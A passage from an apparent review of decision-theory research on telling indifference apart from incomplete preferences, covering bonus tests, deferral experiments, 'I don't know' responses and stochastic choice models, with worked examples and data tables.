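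The evidence that these people had gaps is also modest. Among participants who had to choose, five fitted a complete evaluation perfectly and no one fitted the second model perfectly. When a complete evaluation was not the best fit in that group, it was worse by an average of only 1.4 points out of 50. The incomplete model also has more chances to fit by luck, since six options allow 130,023 different sets of strict judgements, about 28 times as many as complete evaluations can produce.

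Some of the gaps in participants' preferences may have been temporary. Gerasimou fitted the models separately to the first and second 25 menus each participant saw. Of the 77 people in the forced group whose choices some model explained, 14 were best described by the undominated model in the first half and by a complete evaluation in the second. Gerasimou suggests that they may have learned their preferences as they went along.

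#### Menu size and the payment rule

People who had to choose accepted more than one option much more often from larger menus. They ticked both options on 16% of two-option menus, but two or more on 54% of three-option menus. No model in which people tick exactly the best or the undominated options can account for all these ticks, because every such model satisfies alpha, which requires anyone who accepts X and Y from {X, Y, Z} to accept both from {X, Y}.

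The average participant ticked both options on about 2.4 of the 15 two-option menus. Each pair of options appears together on four of the three-option menus, so under alpha she could have ticked a pair together on those menus at most about 10 times (2.4 × 4). She did so about 13 times, counting a menu on which she ticked all three options as three cases. So in more than a quarter of the cases where people ticked a pair together on a three-option menu, they did not tick both options when offered only that pair.

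This pattern would arise if people loosened their standard of acceptance on larger menus, as in Bouacida's best-fitting model, but the payment rule could also produce it. On a two-option menu, ticking both options leads to a random draw because every option is ticked. On a three-option menu, someone who ticks two still makes the final choice herself. If she can't compare the two and would rather decide than leave it to chance, she has a reason to tick only one on the smaller menu and both on the larger.

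This matters for finding gaps because the observer infers strict judgements most directly from two-option menus. If a person ticks only one option there to avoid a random draw, she appears to have a strict preference, and the observer misses some of her gaps. Gerasimou considers the alternative of always drawing at random from the ticked options, and explains that the rule keeps the design comparable with an earlier experiment in which people could choose only one option.

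### When the observer cannot choose the menus

Bouacida and Gerasimou each chose which menus people saw and included every pair of options. An observer of everyday choices has to work with whatever menus come up. Cajueiro and Ribeiro show that testing for an incomplete evaluation is then computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations.

Testing whether choices fit a complete and transitive evaluation is comparatively easy, because a computer can quickly check even a long record of choices for chains that violate congruence.

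If the evaluation may be incomplete, a rejection is harder to interpret. Suppose a diner accepts curry, pie and salad from a menu and rejects soup. At least one of the three dishes must beat soup, but the observer doesn't know which. With three possible explanations for each rejection, a record of 20 such rejections allows about 3.5 billion combinations (3²⁰). Each combination is a different hypothesis about the diner's strict judgements. It may violate transitivity, or conflict with an occasion on which the diner accepted the supposedly inferior dish when the better one was available. The observer can often rule out many combinations at once, but when a problem is computationally hard, the running time of every known method grows explosively in the worst cases.

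Two-option menus remove this difficulty, because only one dish could have beaten the rejected one. Having few options also helps. Gerasimou's software takes less than 12 seconds per model for all the participants in a treatment, but it searches every possible evaluation of only six options. With a seventh option, the number of incomplete evaluations that contain a tie rises from 75,541 to more than 3.3 million.

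Testing the model on which someone accepts exactly the undominated options could require infinitely many observations. Suppose she rejects X from a menu that also contains Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ and so on without end, and accepts all the others. If the model is correct, at least one of the others must beat X. The observer now offers her X with Y₁ alone, then X with Y₂ alone, and so on, and she accepts X every time. Each report shows that one more option doesn't beat X. The whole infinite record therefore refutes the model, but no finite part of it does, because even after a million reports some untried option could still beat X.

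If her evaluation were complete, the first of these offers would have been enough. She accepted Y₁ and rejected X from the long menu, so Y₁ would have to be strictly better than X, and she couldn't then accept X from {X, Y₁}. The problem can't arise if there are only finitely many options. But a consumer's budget contains infinitely many bundles when goods are divisible, so infinite menus are standard in economic theory.

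Cajueiro and Ribeiro also provide tools for records that show only some of the options a person would accept, and use them to compare the complete and incomplete models on data from three existing experiments. Such records constrain the incomplete model much less, because an option the person did not choose may also have been acceptable.

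## Using small bonuses when only single choices are observed

Most records of choice show only one pick at a time, and an indifferent person who tosses a coin probably does it in private. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that an observer can see an indifferent agent randomise. Danan finds this assumption hard to justify, because an indifferent agent could just as well pick one option outright or randomise in private. But the observer can still change the options slightly and see whether the pick changes.

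### Savage's suggestion

In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), Savage suggests attaching a bonus to an option. If someone picks A over B but considers them equivalent, any bonus added to B, however small, should make them pick B instead. If they strictly prefer A, a small enough bonus should not change their choice. Savage's options are acts whose consequences depend on how the world turns out, so the bonus must be added to every possible consequence.

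Savage was not fully satisfied with this test, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. But he objected more strongly to the alternative of asking people whether they had felt a definite preference or decided haphazardly. He thought it very important that decisions, not answers to introspective questions, determine what a person prefers.

Savage's theory also assumes that the person can rank every pair of acts. He considered allowing some pairs to be incomparable, which would fit the experience of wavering between them, but guessed that this would be "a blind alley". He conceded that only an enthusiastic attempt could settle the question.

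### Danan's theorem

Danan turned Savage's remark into a theorem that doesn't depend on money. The options only need to form a topological space, which means roughly that some can be arbitrarily close to others, as baskets of fruit are when they differ by a few grams. The theorem assumes compatibility, completeness of both the behavioural preference and the evaluation, and two further conditions on the evaluation.

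- *Upper semi-continuity*: if options arbitrarily close to X are at least as good as Y, then X is at least as good as Y.
- *Strong upper non-satiation*: if X is at least as good as Y, then some options arbitrarily close to X are strictly better than Y.

The evaluation doesn't have to be transitive. If it is, the last assumption follows from a more familiar one, that every option has something strictly better arbitrarily close to it.

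Let W(Y) be the set of options that the agent picks over Y. The *closure* of this set, cl W(Y), contains its members and any other option that has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. Danan proves that the agent judges X at least as good as Y (X ≽ Y) exactly when X is in cl W(Y).

1. Suppose X is at least as good as Y. By non-satiation, some options arbitrarily close to X are strictly better than Y. By compatibility the agent picks them over Y, so X is in the closure.
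2. Suppose X is in the closure. The agent then picks options arbitrarily close to X over Y. By compatibility, Y is not strictly better than any of these options, so by completeness each of them is at least as good as Y. By semi-continuity, X is too.

An observer who knows every pick between two options can work out the closure, so the assumptions identify the evaluation.

Indifference appears as a discontinuity in behaviour. If the agent picks X over Y but picks options arbitrarily close to Y over X, then by the formula X and Y are each at least as good as the other, so the agent is indifferent between them. A tiny change in Y reverses the choice because it breaks a tie that the agent had settled by simply picking X. If the agent picks X over Y and over everything sufficiently close to Y, then X is strictly better.

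When the options carry money bonuses, the formula becomes Savage's test: X is at least as good as Y exactly when the agent picks X plus a bonus over Y, however small the bonus. Danan notes that quality or time could replace money, provided the agent always judges higher quality or an earlier date to be better and the observer can always make the improvement smaller.

### The shopper's baskets

Danan's shopper from the earlier example, who compares baskets by total fruit and then by apples, picks 2 kilos of apples and 1 of oranges over 1 kilo of apples and 2 of oranges. If the grocer adds ten grams of oranges to the second basket, she picks that one instead. She would do the same for one gram, so by Danan's formula she is indifferent between the original baskets.

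If the first basket contains 2 kilos of each fruit, ten grams won't change her mind. She keeps picking the first basket until the grocer has added more than a kilo of oranges to the other, so she judges the first strictly better.

Her picks alone are compatible with many evaluations, including the four in this table. The assumptions exclude all but the last.

| Possible evaluation | Why the assumptions exclude it |
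|---|---|
| Total first, then apples | Not semi-continuous: 1 kilo of apples and 2 of oranges is worse than the reverse, but better with any extra fruit |
| All baskets equally good | Satiated: no basket is strictly better than any other |
| Total in whole kilos, ignoring fractions | Satiated: no basket close to one of 3.5 kilos is strictly better than it |
| Total quantity | Not excluded |

A shopper with the third evaluation might care only about whole kilos and take the heavier basket out of habit when the difference is smaller. She would make the same choices as a shopper who cares about every gram, so anyone applying the theorem would conclude that she cares about every gram too. Non-satiation is therefore a substantial assumption about how finely people judge, although economists often make it without comment.

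A shopper's picks may form a cycle even when the evaluation behind them is transitive. Danan supposes that the shopper picks 2 kilos of apples over 1 kilo of each fruit, 1 kilo of each over 2 kilos of oranges, and 2 kilos of oranges over 2 kilos of apples. The formula still recovers the shopper's transitive evaluation, which ranks baskets by total quantity, because adding a gram to the rejected basket reverses every pick. Danan recommends a similar check to experimenters. If people's choices seem to violate an axiom, the evidence is stronger when the pattern persists despite a small bonus.

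Even without the circle, no ordinary utility function reproduces the shopper's picks, because it would have to give different numbers to baskets with the same total. The total is a *pseudo-utility* function, meaning that she always picks the basket with the higher number, but equal numbers don't determine her pick. Danan also gives conditions under which an agent's picks have a continuous pseudo-utility function that represents the evaluation behind them.

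### Which picks fit the assumptions

The observer can check whether the picks are consistent with a semi-continuous evaluation, but not whether the agent's evaluation actually is semi-continuous. By Danan's characterisation theorem, a complete behavioural preference is compatible with some complete, semi-continuous and strongly non-satiated evaluation if and only if the preference is strongly non-satiated and *upper archimedean*. When such an evaluation exists, it is unique.

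A behavioural preference is upper archimedean if, whenever the agent picks X over Y, there are options arbitrarily close to X that it picks over everything sufficiently close to Y. With money bonuses, if the agent picks X over Y, the observer can add any bonus to X and then find a bonus for Y small enough that the agent still picks X. The shopper satisfies the condition even though her picks are discontinuous. If the grocer adds ten grams to the basket she picked and five grams to the other, she will still pick the same basket.

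Danan describes an agent that fails the condition. It picks the larger of two numbers, but treats every irrational number as its own negative, so √2 counts as −√2. Rational and irrational numbers lie arbitrarily close together, so its picks are discontinuous almost everywhere. Applied to these picks, the formula would tie −5 with every number between −5 and 5. Nothing close to 0 would then be strictly better than −5, although 0 would be at least as good. This violates non-satiation, so no evaluation satisfies the assumptions.

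Such a failure means that at least one assumption is false, but the assumptions may still be false if the picks pass.

### When the agent cannot compare the options

The second half of Danan's proof depends on completeness. If the agent picks options close to X over Y, compatibility implies only that Y is not strictly better than those options. Without completeness, those options may be noncomparable with Y.

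Suppose the person choosing between the law job and the orchestra seat judges one better than the other only when it pays over $1,000 more, and otherwise can't compare them. If she always chooses law when she can't compare them, she chooses the orchestra only when it pays over $1,000 more.

These picks satisfy every condition of the characterisation theorem. In the one evaluation it recovers, the law job is worth the same as the orchestra seat plus $1,000. If she always chose the orchestra instead, the orchestra seat would be worth the same as the law job plus $1,000 in the recovered evaluation. Her judgement is the same in both cases, but the two estimates of how much more she values law than music differ by $2,000. The apparent point of indifference is an edge of the range in which she can't compare the careers, and her habit determines which edge the observer finds.

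The bonus test is still somewhat useful without completeness. Let A+ and B+ again be jobs A and B with the same small bonus, and suppose that the person's evaluation is transitive and that she judges more money better. The table shows what an observer who assumes compatibility can infer about A and B from two picks.

| Pick from {A, B+} | Pick from {A+, B} | If the evaluation is complete | If it may be incomplete |
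|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | A strictly better | A strictly better, or noncomparable |
| B+ | B | B strictly better | B strictly better, or noncomparable |
| B+ | A+ | Equally good, or a difference no larger than the bonus | The same possibilities, or noncomparable |
| A | B | Impossible | Noncomparable |

Turning down a bonus rules out indifference, as in the small-improvement test, but taking the bonus both times doesn't show that she can compare the jobs. This matters to the planner who wants to know whether moving from B to A would harm someone who picked B. If that person picks A as soon as it comes with any bonus, the planner can conclude that they are indifferent only by assuming completeness.

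Only the crossed picks in the last row establish noncomparability. An agent that chooses by a fixed ranking, with more money ranked above less, never makes these picks, because it would have to rank A above B+, B+ above B, B above A+ and A+ above A, which is circular. The picks can cross only if something other than the options affects them, such as which job the person already holds or a coin she tosses in private. If she tosses a fair coin whenever she can't compare two offers, and she can't compare the offers in either pair here, her picks cross one time in four. Like the earlier tests for noncomparability, this one relies on transitivity.

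For incomplete evaluations, Danan refers readers to a 2003 working paper, *A Behavioral Model of Individual Welfare*. As Manzini and Mariotti (2004) describe it in *How vague can one be?*, the working paper lets the agent choose A, choose B, or keep both available and decide later. Under its "learning-then-acting" axiom, an agent is unable to compare A and B exactly when it strictly prefers this flexible option to each of them.

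Unlike compatibility, the axiom links noncomparability to behaviour, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2004) built an experiment on this approach. But the axiom is open to doubt because, as Manzini and Mariotti point out, someone who can't compare two options might still prefer taking either of them to leaving the decision open.

Small bonuses are still useful in this approach, because a person who doesn't mind when she decides might postpone anyway. Danan reports that the researchers in the experiment attached a small gain to deciding immediately and checked that people still chose to postpone. Choosing to postpone despite the bonus rules out indifference between deciding now and deciding later, and the axiom then connects the strict preference for postponing to a gap in the evaluation.

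### Finite bonuses and noisy choice

Danan's formula requires the observer to try arbitrarily small bonuses, which nobody can pay. Danan acknowledges that this may be why experimenters usually let people randomise or delegate their choices instead, but argues that even an ordinary small bonus could improve on those methods.

Suppose someone picks A over B, but picks B with a $100 bonus over A. Assuming completeness, this shows only that A is worth at most $100 more to them than B. Repeating the test with $10 and then $1 narrows the range, but no finite number of picks can reduce it to zero and establish indifference. A single pick can rule out indifference, though, if they turn down B with a $1 bonus.

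Bouacida, whose method pays people a bonus for keeping several options, notes that the resulting error, measured in money, can't exceed the bonus. An error of a few cents per person may be acceptable to a planner but not to a theorist testing whether an axiom holds exactly.

Bouacida also considers following Danan more closely by adding the bonus to each option in turn. This takes two extra choices for every pair, or 12 for four options and 380 for twenty. But it can reveal more than indifference, because transitive indifference can't explain why someone would be willing to accept either option whichever one carries the bonus. Paying people to keep several options requires fewer choices but doesn't provide this direct check.

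A bonus can also be too small. Suppose the agent that registers only differences of more than one unit selects law whenever it registers no difference. If the two jobs are worth the same and the orchestra seat comes with a bonus of half a unit, the agent still picks law. The observer would then wrongly infer a strict preference for law, although the agent ranks the jobs as equal with or without the bonus. This agent violates non-satiation, because no option close to another is strictly better than it. The observer therefore needs a bonus large enough for the agent to care about but too small to outweigh a real preference, so Savage's objection applies again.

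In *The random thickness of indifference*, Duffy and Smith (2024) studied how reliably people choose the better of two options when the difference is hard to see. They asked 113 people to choose between two lines on a screen. Participants could view only one line at a time, but as often as they liked. The longer line was always 240 pixels long and worth $10. The shorter line's value fell with its length, reaching zero at 210 pixels. Participants knew that one line was always longer, and the experimenters paid them for a random selection of their choices.

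| Length of shorter line (pixels) | Difference in payment | How often people picked the longer line |
|---|---|---|
| 239 | $0.33 | 49.7% |
| 238 | $0.67 | 57% |
| 235 | $1.67 | 69% |
| 229 | $3.67 | 85% |
| 210 | $10.00 | 99% |

These results show that when options are hard to assess, choices can shift gradually toward the better one. Danan's criterion for indifference is an abrupt reversal, and an observer who sees one noisy choice at each bonus can't tell where such a reversal would occur. The results don't show that people ignore 33 cents, because participants had to judge the difference by eye, whereas an experimenter can tell people that one option comes with a bonus.

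Noise can also produce the crossed picks that would otherwise establish noncomparability. Suppose a person judges A and B equally good, but a bonus sways her only as reliably as the $1.67 difference did in the experiment, so she passes up the bonus about 31% of the time. If her errors are independent, she picks both A over B+ and B over A+ in about one of every ten pairs of trials (0.31 × 0.31), even though her evaluation has no gap.

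Even indifference may vary from one occasion to the next. In another part of the experiment, participants could express indifference and let the computer choose a line at random. For the two most similar lines, 58 of the 113 participants expressed indifference at least once in five trials, but only one did every time. Danan's theorem assumes that all the picks come from one fixed evaluation, so an observer can't safely combine picks from different occasions if the agent's judgement of the same pair changes.

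## Letting the agent postpone, decline or report that it cannot rank

Someone who can't choose between job offers from a law firm and an orchestra could ask for another week, let both offers lapse, or say that she doesn't know which she prefers. Economists have run experiments that offer people such responses alongside the options. An indifferent person has little use for these responses, so they might let an observer distinguish gaps in preference from ties, which a pick can't do. But the observer must also assume something about how people with gaps behave. Compatibility doesn't provide that assumption, because it restricts choices only between options that the agent ranks.

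### Choosing to decide later

Danan's dissertation models postponement with the axiom from the 2003 working paper, under the name "reflecting-then-acting". By this axiom, x and y are noncomparable exactly when the person strictly prefers keeping the menu {x, y} for later to committing to either option now. Economists traditionally explain a preference for flexibility by people's uncertainty about their own tastes, and the axiom connects this idea to gaps in an evaluation.

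Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used the axiom to test whether people can rank simple gambles. Participants came to two sessions a week apart. In the first, they saw pairs, each made up of a sure sum and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. For each pair, they could commit to one option for a small extra payment or postpone the choice until the second session. In that session, the experimenters drew one of each participant's decisions at random. Participants who had committed had to keep the option they had chosen, while those who had postponed had to choose.

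Suppose, for illustration, that the lottery pays $5 or $15, the sure sum is $9, and committing adds ten cents. A person who waits gives up the ten cents whichever option she later takes. If she thought the lottery and the cash equally good, she would prefer either one with the ten cents to either one without it, so she would commit. If the experimenters vary the sure sum, someone with a complete ranking should commit to the lottery when the sum is low and to the cash when it is high. Someone whose ranking has a gap should prefer to wait when the sum falls within some range in between.

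An earlier version of the study, *Are preferences incomplete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2004), reported an average incompleteness of about 17%, on a measure where a person with complete preferences would score zero. Among participants whose choices fitted the theory, two-thirds scored above zero. The study found no significant relationship between how risky a lottery was and how easily people could compare it with a sure payment. The 2006 version again found significant incompleteness, and found that the usual result of risk aversion largely holds despite it.

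### Whether a wish to wait reveals a gap

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that postponing reveals indecision only if incomplete preferences and a taste for flexibility are linked. The axiom assumes that each implies the other, and either implication could be false.

A person may want to wait even when she has no gap in her preferences. Suppose the orchestra seat is worth 10 to her if a friend also joins and 0 if not, the law job is worth 6 either way, and she will hear from the friend next week. If the friend is equally likely to join or not, the orchestra seat is worth 5 on average, so today she ranks the law job higher. If she waits, she can take the orchestra seat if the friend joins and the law job if not, which is worth 8 on average. She would therefore give up anything less than 2 to wait, and an observer who applied the axiom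 would wrongly conclude that she can't compare the jobs.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer's participants had little to learn about the options, because they already knew the sure sum, the prizes and the odds, but their circumstances could still change. Someone who finds out during the week that her car needs repairs may then prefer the sure cash. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes a later experiment with lotteries in which people could also defer at a cost, but had to choose at the end of the experiment rather than a week later, which left much less time for their circumstances to change.

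Shortening the delay doesn't remove other motives for postponing. *The psychology of doing nothing*, a review of research on why people avoid decisions, emphasizes anticipated regret. A person who judges the cash slightly better may still put off taking it because she would hate to learn that the lottery had paid $15.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists lack of time and the amount of computation required among the reasons a person may fail to resolve a comparison. Someone who postpones because she hasn't yet worked out what she thinks does have a gap in her preferences, but further thought might close it, and her postponement doesn't show whether it would.

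The axiom can also fail in the other direction, because a person may have a gap and see no point in waiting. If she has already considered everything about law and music, she may not expect to be any wiser in a week. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, designed an experiment around the hypothesis that people's attitude to having a choice depends on whether they can compare the options and on when any difficulty gets resolved. An agent that settles every gap by a fixed ranking also has no reason to wait, so letting it postpone reveals its gaps no better than its picks do.

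*Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* examines the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." Under the independence and continuity conditions that economists usually impose on choices between menus, anyone who follows this rule and is even slightly indecisive must prefer flexibility everywhere, meaning she never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it. But people sometimes do prefer the smaller menu, as when a dieter picks the café that doesn't serve cake. An observer who accepts both the rule and the usual conditions would have to conclude that the dieter can compare everything, which is hard to believe.

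Cettolin and Riedl are right that Danan and Ziegelmeyer rely on an assumption, but an observer who only wants to detect gaps needs just half of it: that a strict preference for waiting implies a gap. The dieter and the person who expects to be no wiser are counterexamples to the other half. If only that half fails, the experiment misses some gaps but produces no false positives. Any method based on choices also needs some link between behaviour and evaluation. Cettolin and Riedl's own experiment, which offers a coin flip instead of a delay, depends on people with gaps finding the coin flip attractive.

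The more serious difficulty is that people whose preferences have no gaps may also have reasons to wait. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a design that makes waiting less useful to such people. Anyone who defers a choice between two lotteries, and then has that choice drawn for payment, must accept some chance of getting each. A person who expects to know later which lottery she wants therefore can't use the delay to get it for certain. However, the option to defer might still attract people who like to randomise.

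### Paying to avoid a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to a bookshop for an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, and left with neither, although he would have bought one if it had been the only one there. If buying nothing counts as an ordinary option, his choices violate Sen's alpha, which requires him to pick "nothing" when there is one encyclopedia if he picks it when there are two. Economists can avoid this conclusion by treating not choosing as a separate response, for which the choice function returns the empty set. The consistency axioms then apply only to menus from which the person picked something.

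Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, quote the story and ask whether people choose more consistently when nobody forces them to choose. In two experiments at St Andrews, participants saw all 26 menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but were awkward to compare. For example, one was wireless but came from a little-known brand, while others were basic models from famous brands. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could instead answer "I'm not choosing now".

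At the end, each participant made a final choice from one randomly drawn menu, and one participant in four received the chosen headset. Winners who had deferred at that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while winners who changed an earlier pick paid £4 and £6.

About 35% of the people who could defer did so at least once, and those people deferred at almost half of the menus on average. In the table, which combines the two experiments, people count as fully consistent if their picks never violated the weak axiom or congruence.

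| | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 128 | 154 |
| Fully consistent | 57% | 71% |
| Average Houtman-Maks score | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Fully consistent, minus the rate for random choosers | 57 points | 61 points |

The last row matters because someone who makes fewer choices has fewer opportunities to contradict herself. Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who chose at random from the same menus as each participant, and subtracted the share of these simulated people who were consistent. This adjustment shrinks the difference between the groups from 14 percentage points to about four. In another experiment, with pairs of lotteries, they found no significant overall difference in consistency between people who could defer and people who couldn't.

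A personality questionnaire provides better evidence that indecision is involved. Among the third of participants who described themselves as most indecisive, 47% were fully consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. Among the least indecisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. People who deferred also had higher indecisiveness scores than people who never did. Some of the improvement among the indecisive may again be because they made fewer choices.

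The researchers also fitted a model that one of the four, Gerasimou, had set out in a 2018 paper. In this model, a person with an incomplete evaluation picks only when some option on the menu is best, and otherwise defers. One participant picked v from {v, w, y} and z from {z, w, y}, but deferred when offered v and z. As the model predicts, this participant also deferred when offered all four options, since neither v nor z was best.

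Among people who deferred at least once, this model fitted 81% better than a complete evaluation did. The complete model is easy to beat here because people never defer in it, so every deferral counts as an error. It is more impressive that the incomplete model fitted 30% of the deferrers perfectly.

#### Other reasons to defer

Some participants may have deferred because they expected to learn something. In the first experiment, everyone could try out the headsets on the drawn menu before making the final choice. Someone who picked early and then changed her mind would pay £4, while someone who deferred would pay £1. Deferring was therefore cheaper on average for anyone who saw more than a one-in-four chance of switching, even if she could rank all the headsets beforehand.

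The second experiment gave participants no chance to try the headsets, and people deferred about as often as in the first. This suggests that the trial wasn't the main reason people deferred, but the researchers also halved the cost of deferring and raised the cost of switching. With these changes, even a one-in-twelve chance of changing one's mind on further reflection was enough to justify deferring, a lower threshold than before.

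The first experiment also included menus with just one headset. Deferring there can't express an inability to compare, and it cost a winner £1 without any benefit. Yet 58 people did it at least once, about 40% of those in the deferral group who had passed a test of the instructions. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these people from the main analysis because their deferrals at larger menus were hard to interpret, but the main results held when they were included. They may have misunderstood the rules or disliked committing to any choice. Either could also explain some deferrals by people who stayed in the sample.

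The evidence gives less support to the explanation that people defer because comparing many options takes effort. People were no more likely to defer when choosing from five headsets than from two. They also didn't defer less as the session went on, as they would have if they had been working out their preferences along the way. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone can't identify an incomplete evaluation.

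### Saying "I don't know"

An experimenter can also ask people whether they can rank two options. But people may answer carelessly if nothing depends on the answer, and if something does, they may choose their answer to get the outcome they want. For example, if the experimenter tosses a coin to decide for anyone who says she can't rank the options, people who enjoy a gamble have a reason to say they can't, even when they can.

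Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried to avoid this by never basing a person's payment on the comparison she was answering. They used her answers to estimate her preferences, predicted what she would choose in a question she had not faced, and paid her according to that prediction. When she said she couldn't rank the options, they left that comparison out of the estimate. She therefore had a reason to answer when she knew her preference, because this made the prediction more accurate, and to say she couldn't rank the options when a guess might distort it.

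The 639 participants in the main sample compared gambles on whether a dictionary's "word of the day" three days later would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. In each of 50 comparisons, they could rank one gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2".

Nielsen and Rigotti used two estimation methods, and neither gives everyone a strict incentive to be honest.

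- One method fits a standard utility function with a single parameter for risk aversion, and uses it to predict the person's choice between two fixed gambles. The prediction may be wrong for someone whose preferences don't have that form, and the method assumes that she can rank the final pair.
- The other method keeps a list of gambles that are supposed to be better than a reference gamble. The list starts with random gambles. Whenever she says that she prefers some gamble to the reference, an improved version of it replaces one on the list. She then receives either the reference or a random gamble from the list. If she believed that the list started out with excellent gambles, she would do best never to report such a preference.

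People gave almost the same answers under both methods, reporting that they didn't know in 2.6% and 2.7% of comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the details of the incentives don't matter much. But the same result would follow if participants ignored the incentives, and they had some reason to ignore them. The instructions only outlined the estimation, and 27% of participants clicked to read more. Only one in ten received any bonus, and a single answer out of 50 could hardly change it. In practice the method may be close to the introspective questioning that Savage wanted to avoid.

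#### How often people reported a gap

Thirty-nine percent of participants said at least once that they didn't know how they ranked two gambles. Participants gave this answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who used it did so in an average of 3.3 comparisons out of 50, and the most anyone used it was 17 times.

Participants seem to have distinguished not knowing from a tie. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Pairs that people couldn't rank also differed more in their payoffs than pairs they called equal. This bears on an assumption that *Indecision Modeling* (2020) says researchers sometimes make, that people are indecisive only when two options are too similar to tell apart. The paper also describes people who can't decide because neither option is good enough, or because both are so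 attractive that choosing is unpleasant.

Uncertainty about the odds explains little of the incompleteness. Of the people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported at least one gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact odds, 37% still reported one. They conclude that the gaps come mostly from people's tastes, in particular from not knowing how much risk they want to take.

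Other kinds of missing information do lead people to say they don't know. Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 more people comparisons with some of the payments concealed. When one gamble paid $14 or an undisclosed amount and the other paid $14 or a different undisclosed amount, 36% couldn't rank them. When formulas made the payments hard to work out as well, about half said they didn't know. In this group, 76% gave that answer at least once. These results confirm that people are willing to say they don't know, but also that they can do so because they lack information or don't want to do algebra. Many of them would presumably have ranked the gambles at once if they had seen the amounts.

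How often people give such answers may also depend on the consequences. Nielsen and Rigotti mention experiments from the 1980s in which the experimenter chose for anyone who answered "I do not know", and only about 10% of people showed indecision. In a later study by Robin Cubitt and colleagues, people could say they were unsure but still had to give a best estimate, which determined their payment, and 87% said at least once that they were unsure. The tasks also differed, so the consequences are not the only possible explanation for the difference in results. Still, none of these percentages is a direct count of people with gaps in their preferences.

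#### When the same people had to choose

Nielsen and Rigotti's participants also made all 50 comparisons without the option of reporting a tie or a gap, some before the other version and some after it. In this version, the researchers paid them in the usual way, by giving them the gamble they had chosen in a randomly drawn comparison.

When people had reported a strict preference in one version, they picked the other gamble in the forced version 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps in their preferences that people don't know they have. Among participants, 95% reversed at least once, and 98% either reversed or reported a gap.

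Occasional slips could produce almost the same figure. Each person reported a strict preference in about 45 comparisons. If each of these had a 6% chance of reversing by accident, about 94% of people would reverse at least one. That rate is plausible, because in a few comparisons one gamble paid more than the other whatever the word turned out to be, and people still failed to rank it higher 11% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't distinguish hidden gaps from preferences that vary at random.

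They put more weight on the finding that the comparisons in which many people reversed their preference were also the ones in which many other people said they didn't know, with correlations of about 0.8. We would expect this if both responses came from gaps in people's preferences. But it would also happen if some pairs were close calls for most people, since a small fluctuation in judgement can reverse a close call and a cautious person may decline to make one.

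Forcing people to choose also made their choices less transitive. Violations of transitivity occurred in 4.0% of forced choices. When people could report ties and gaps, the rate was 1.7% for strict preferences alone and 3.3% with ties included. Of the violations under forced choice, 29% involved a comparison that the same person had called a tie or a gap when allowed to. Such comparisons also appeared in 22% of the cases without a violation, so they were modestly more common among violations. The other 71% of violations involved only pairs that the person had ranked strictly even when ties and gaps were allowed.

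## Repeated choices and offered coin flips

Someone who picks a law job one day and an orchestra job the next may have no preference between them, but she may also have changed her mind or made a mistake. An observer can learn more by offering the same choice repeatedly and recording how often she picks each job, or by adding the option of letting a coin flip decide. Choosing the coin flip is a deliberate decision to randomise, whereas her picks can vary across repetitions without any such intention.

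### Three explanations of varying picks

In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) describe an agent by the probability that it picks each option from each menu. They ask which patterns of probability could come from indifference, which from indecisiveness, and which from experimentation.

- *Indifference*: the agent has a complete and transitive evaluation. It picks each of the best options on a menu some of the time, and never picks anything else.
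- *Indecisiveness*: the agent's evaluation is transitive but may be incomplete. It picks each undominated option some of the time, and never picks anything else.
- *Experimentation*: the agent has a complete and transitive evaluation and picks a best option most often. It sometimes tries other options, but never tries a worse one more often than a better one.

The tests for the first two motives depend only on which options the agent sometimes picks, not on how often it picks them. If we count each of these options as acceptable, the probabilities reduce to a choice function and the earlier theorems apply. Indifference can explain the picks exactly when this choice function satisfies the weak axiom, and indecisiveness can explain them exactly when it satisfies Eliaz and Ok's axiom of non-inferiority. The observer no longer has to ask people to report everything they would accept, but must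 still assume a regular evaluation to tell indifference from indecisiveness.

The test for experimentation uses the order of the choice probabilities. Suppose we count X as at least as good as Y if the agent picks X more often than Y from some menu, or if X is among its most frequent picks from a menu that contains Y. Experimentation can't explain the agent's choices if a chain of these comparisons leads from X to Y, but the agent picks Y more often than X from every menu that contains both and from which it sometimes picks X.

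Suppose the person judges the law job with the bonus (A+) better than the law job without it (A), can't compare either with the orchestra seat (B), and privately tosses a fair coin between undominated offers. She always picks A+ over A, but her picks vary when she chooses between A and B or between A+ and B. Ties alone can't explain this pattern, by the same reasoning as in the small-improvement test.

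| Pattern of picks | Indifference? | Indecisiveness? | Experimentation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot compare the careers and tosses a fair coin | No | Yes | No |
| The same, with a coin that favours one career 60% of the time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Picks the best of three or more options 90% of the time and the second-best 10% | No | No | Yes |
| Picks every option from every menu at least occasionally | Yes | Yes | Depends on the frequencies |

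The person's evaluation is the same in the first two rows, and only her coin differs. If the coin favours the orchestra, her picks also fit someone who likes the orchestra best and sometimes tries law. The observer can therefore rule out experimentation only if the method she uses to choose between options she hasn't ranked happens to favour neither.

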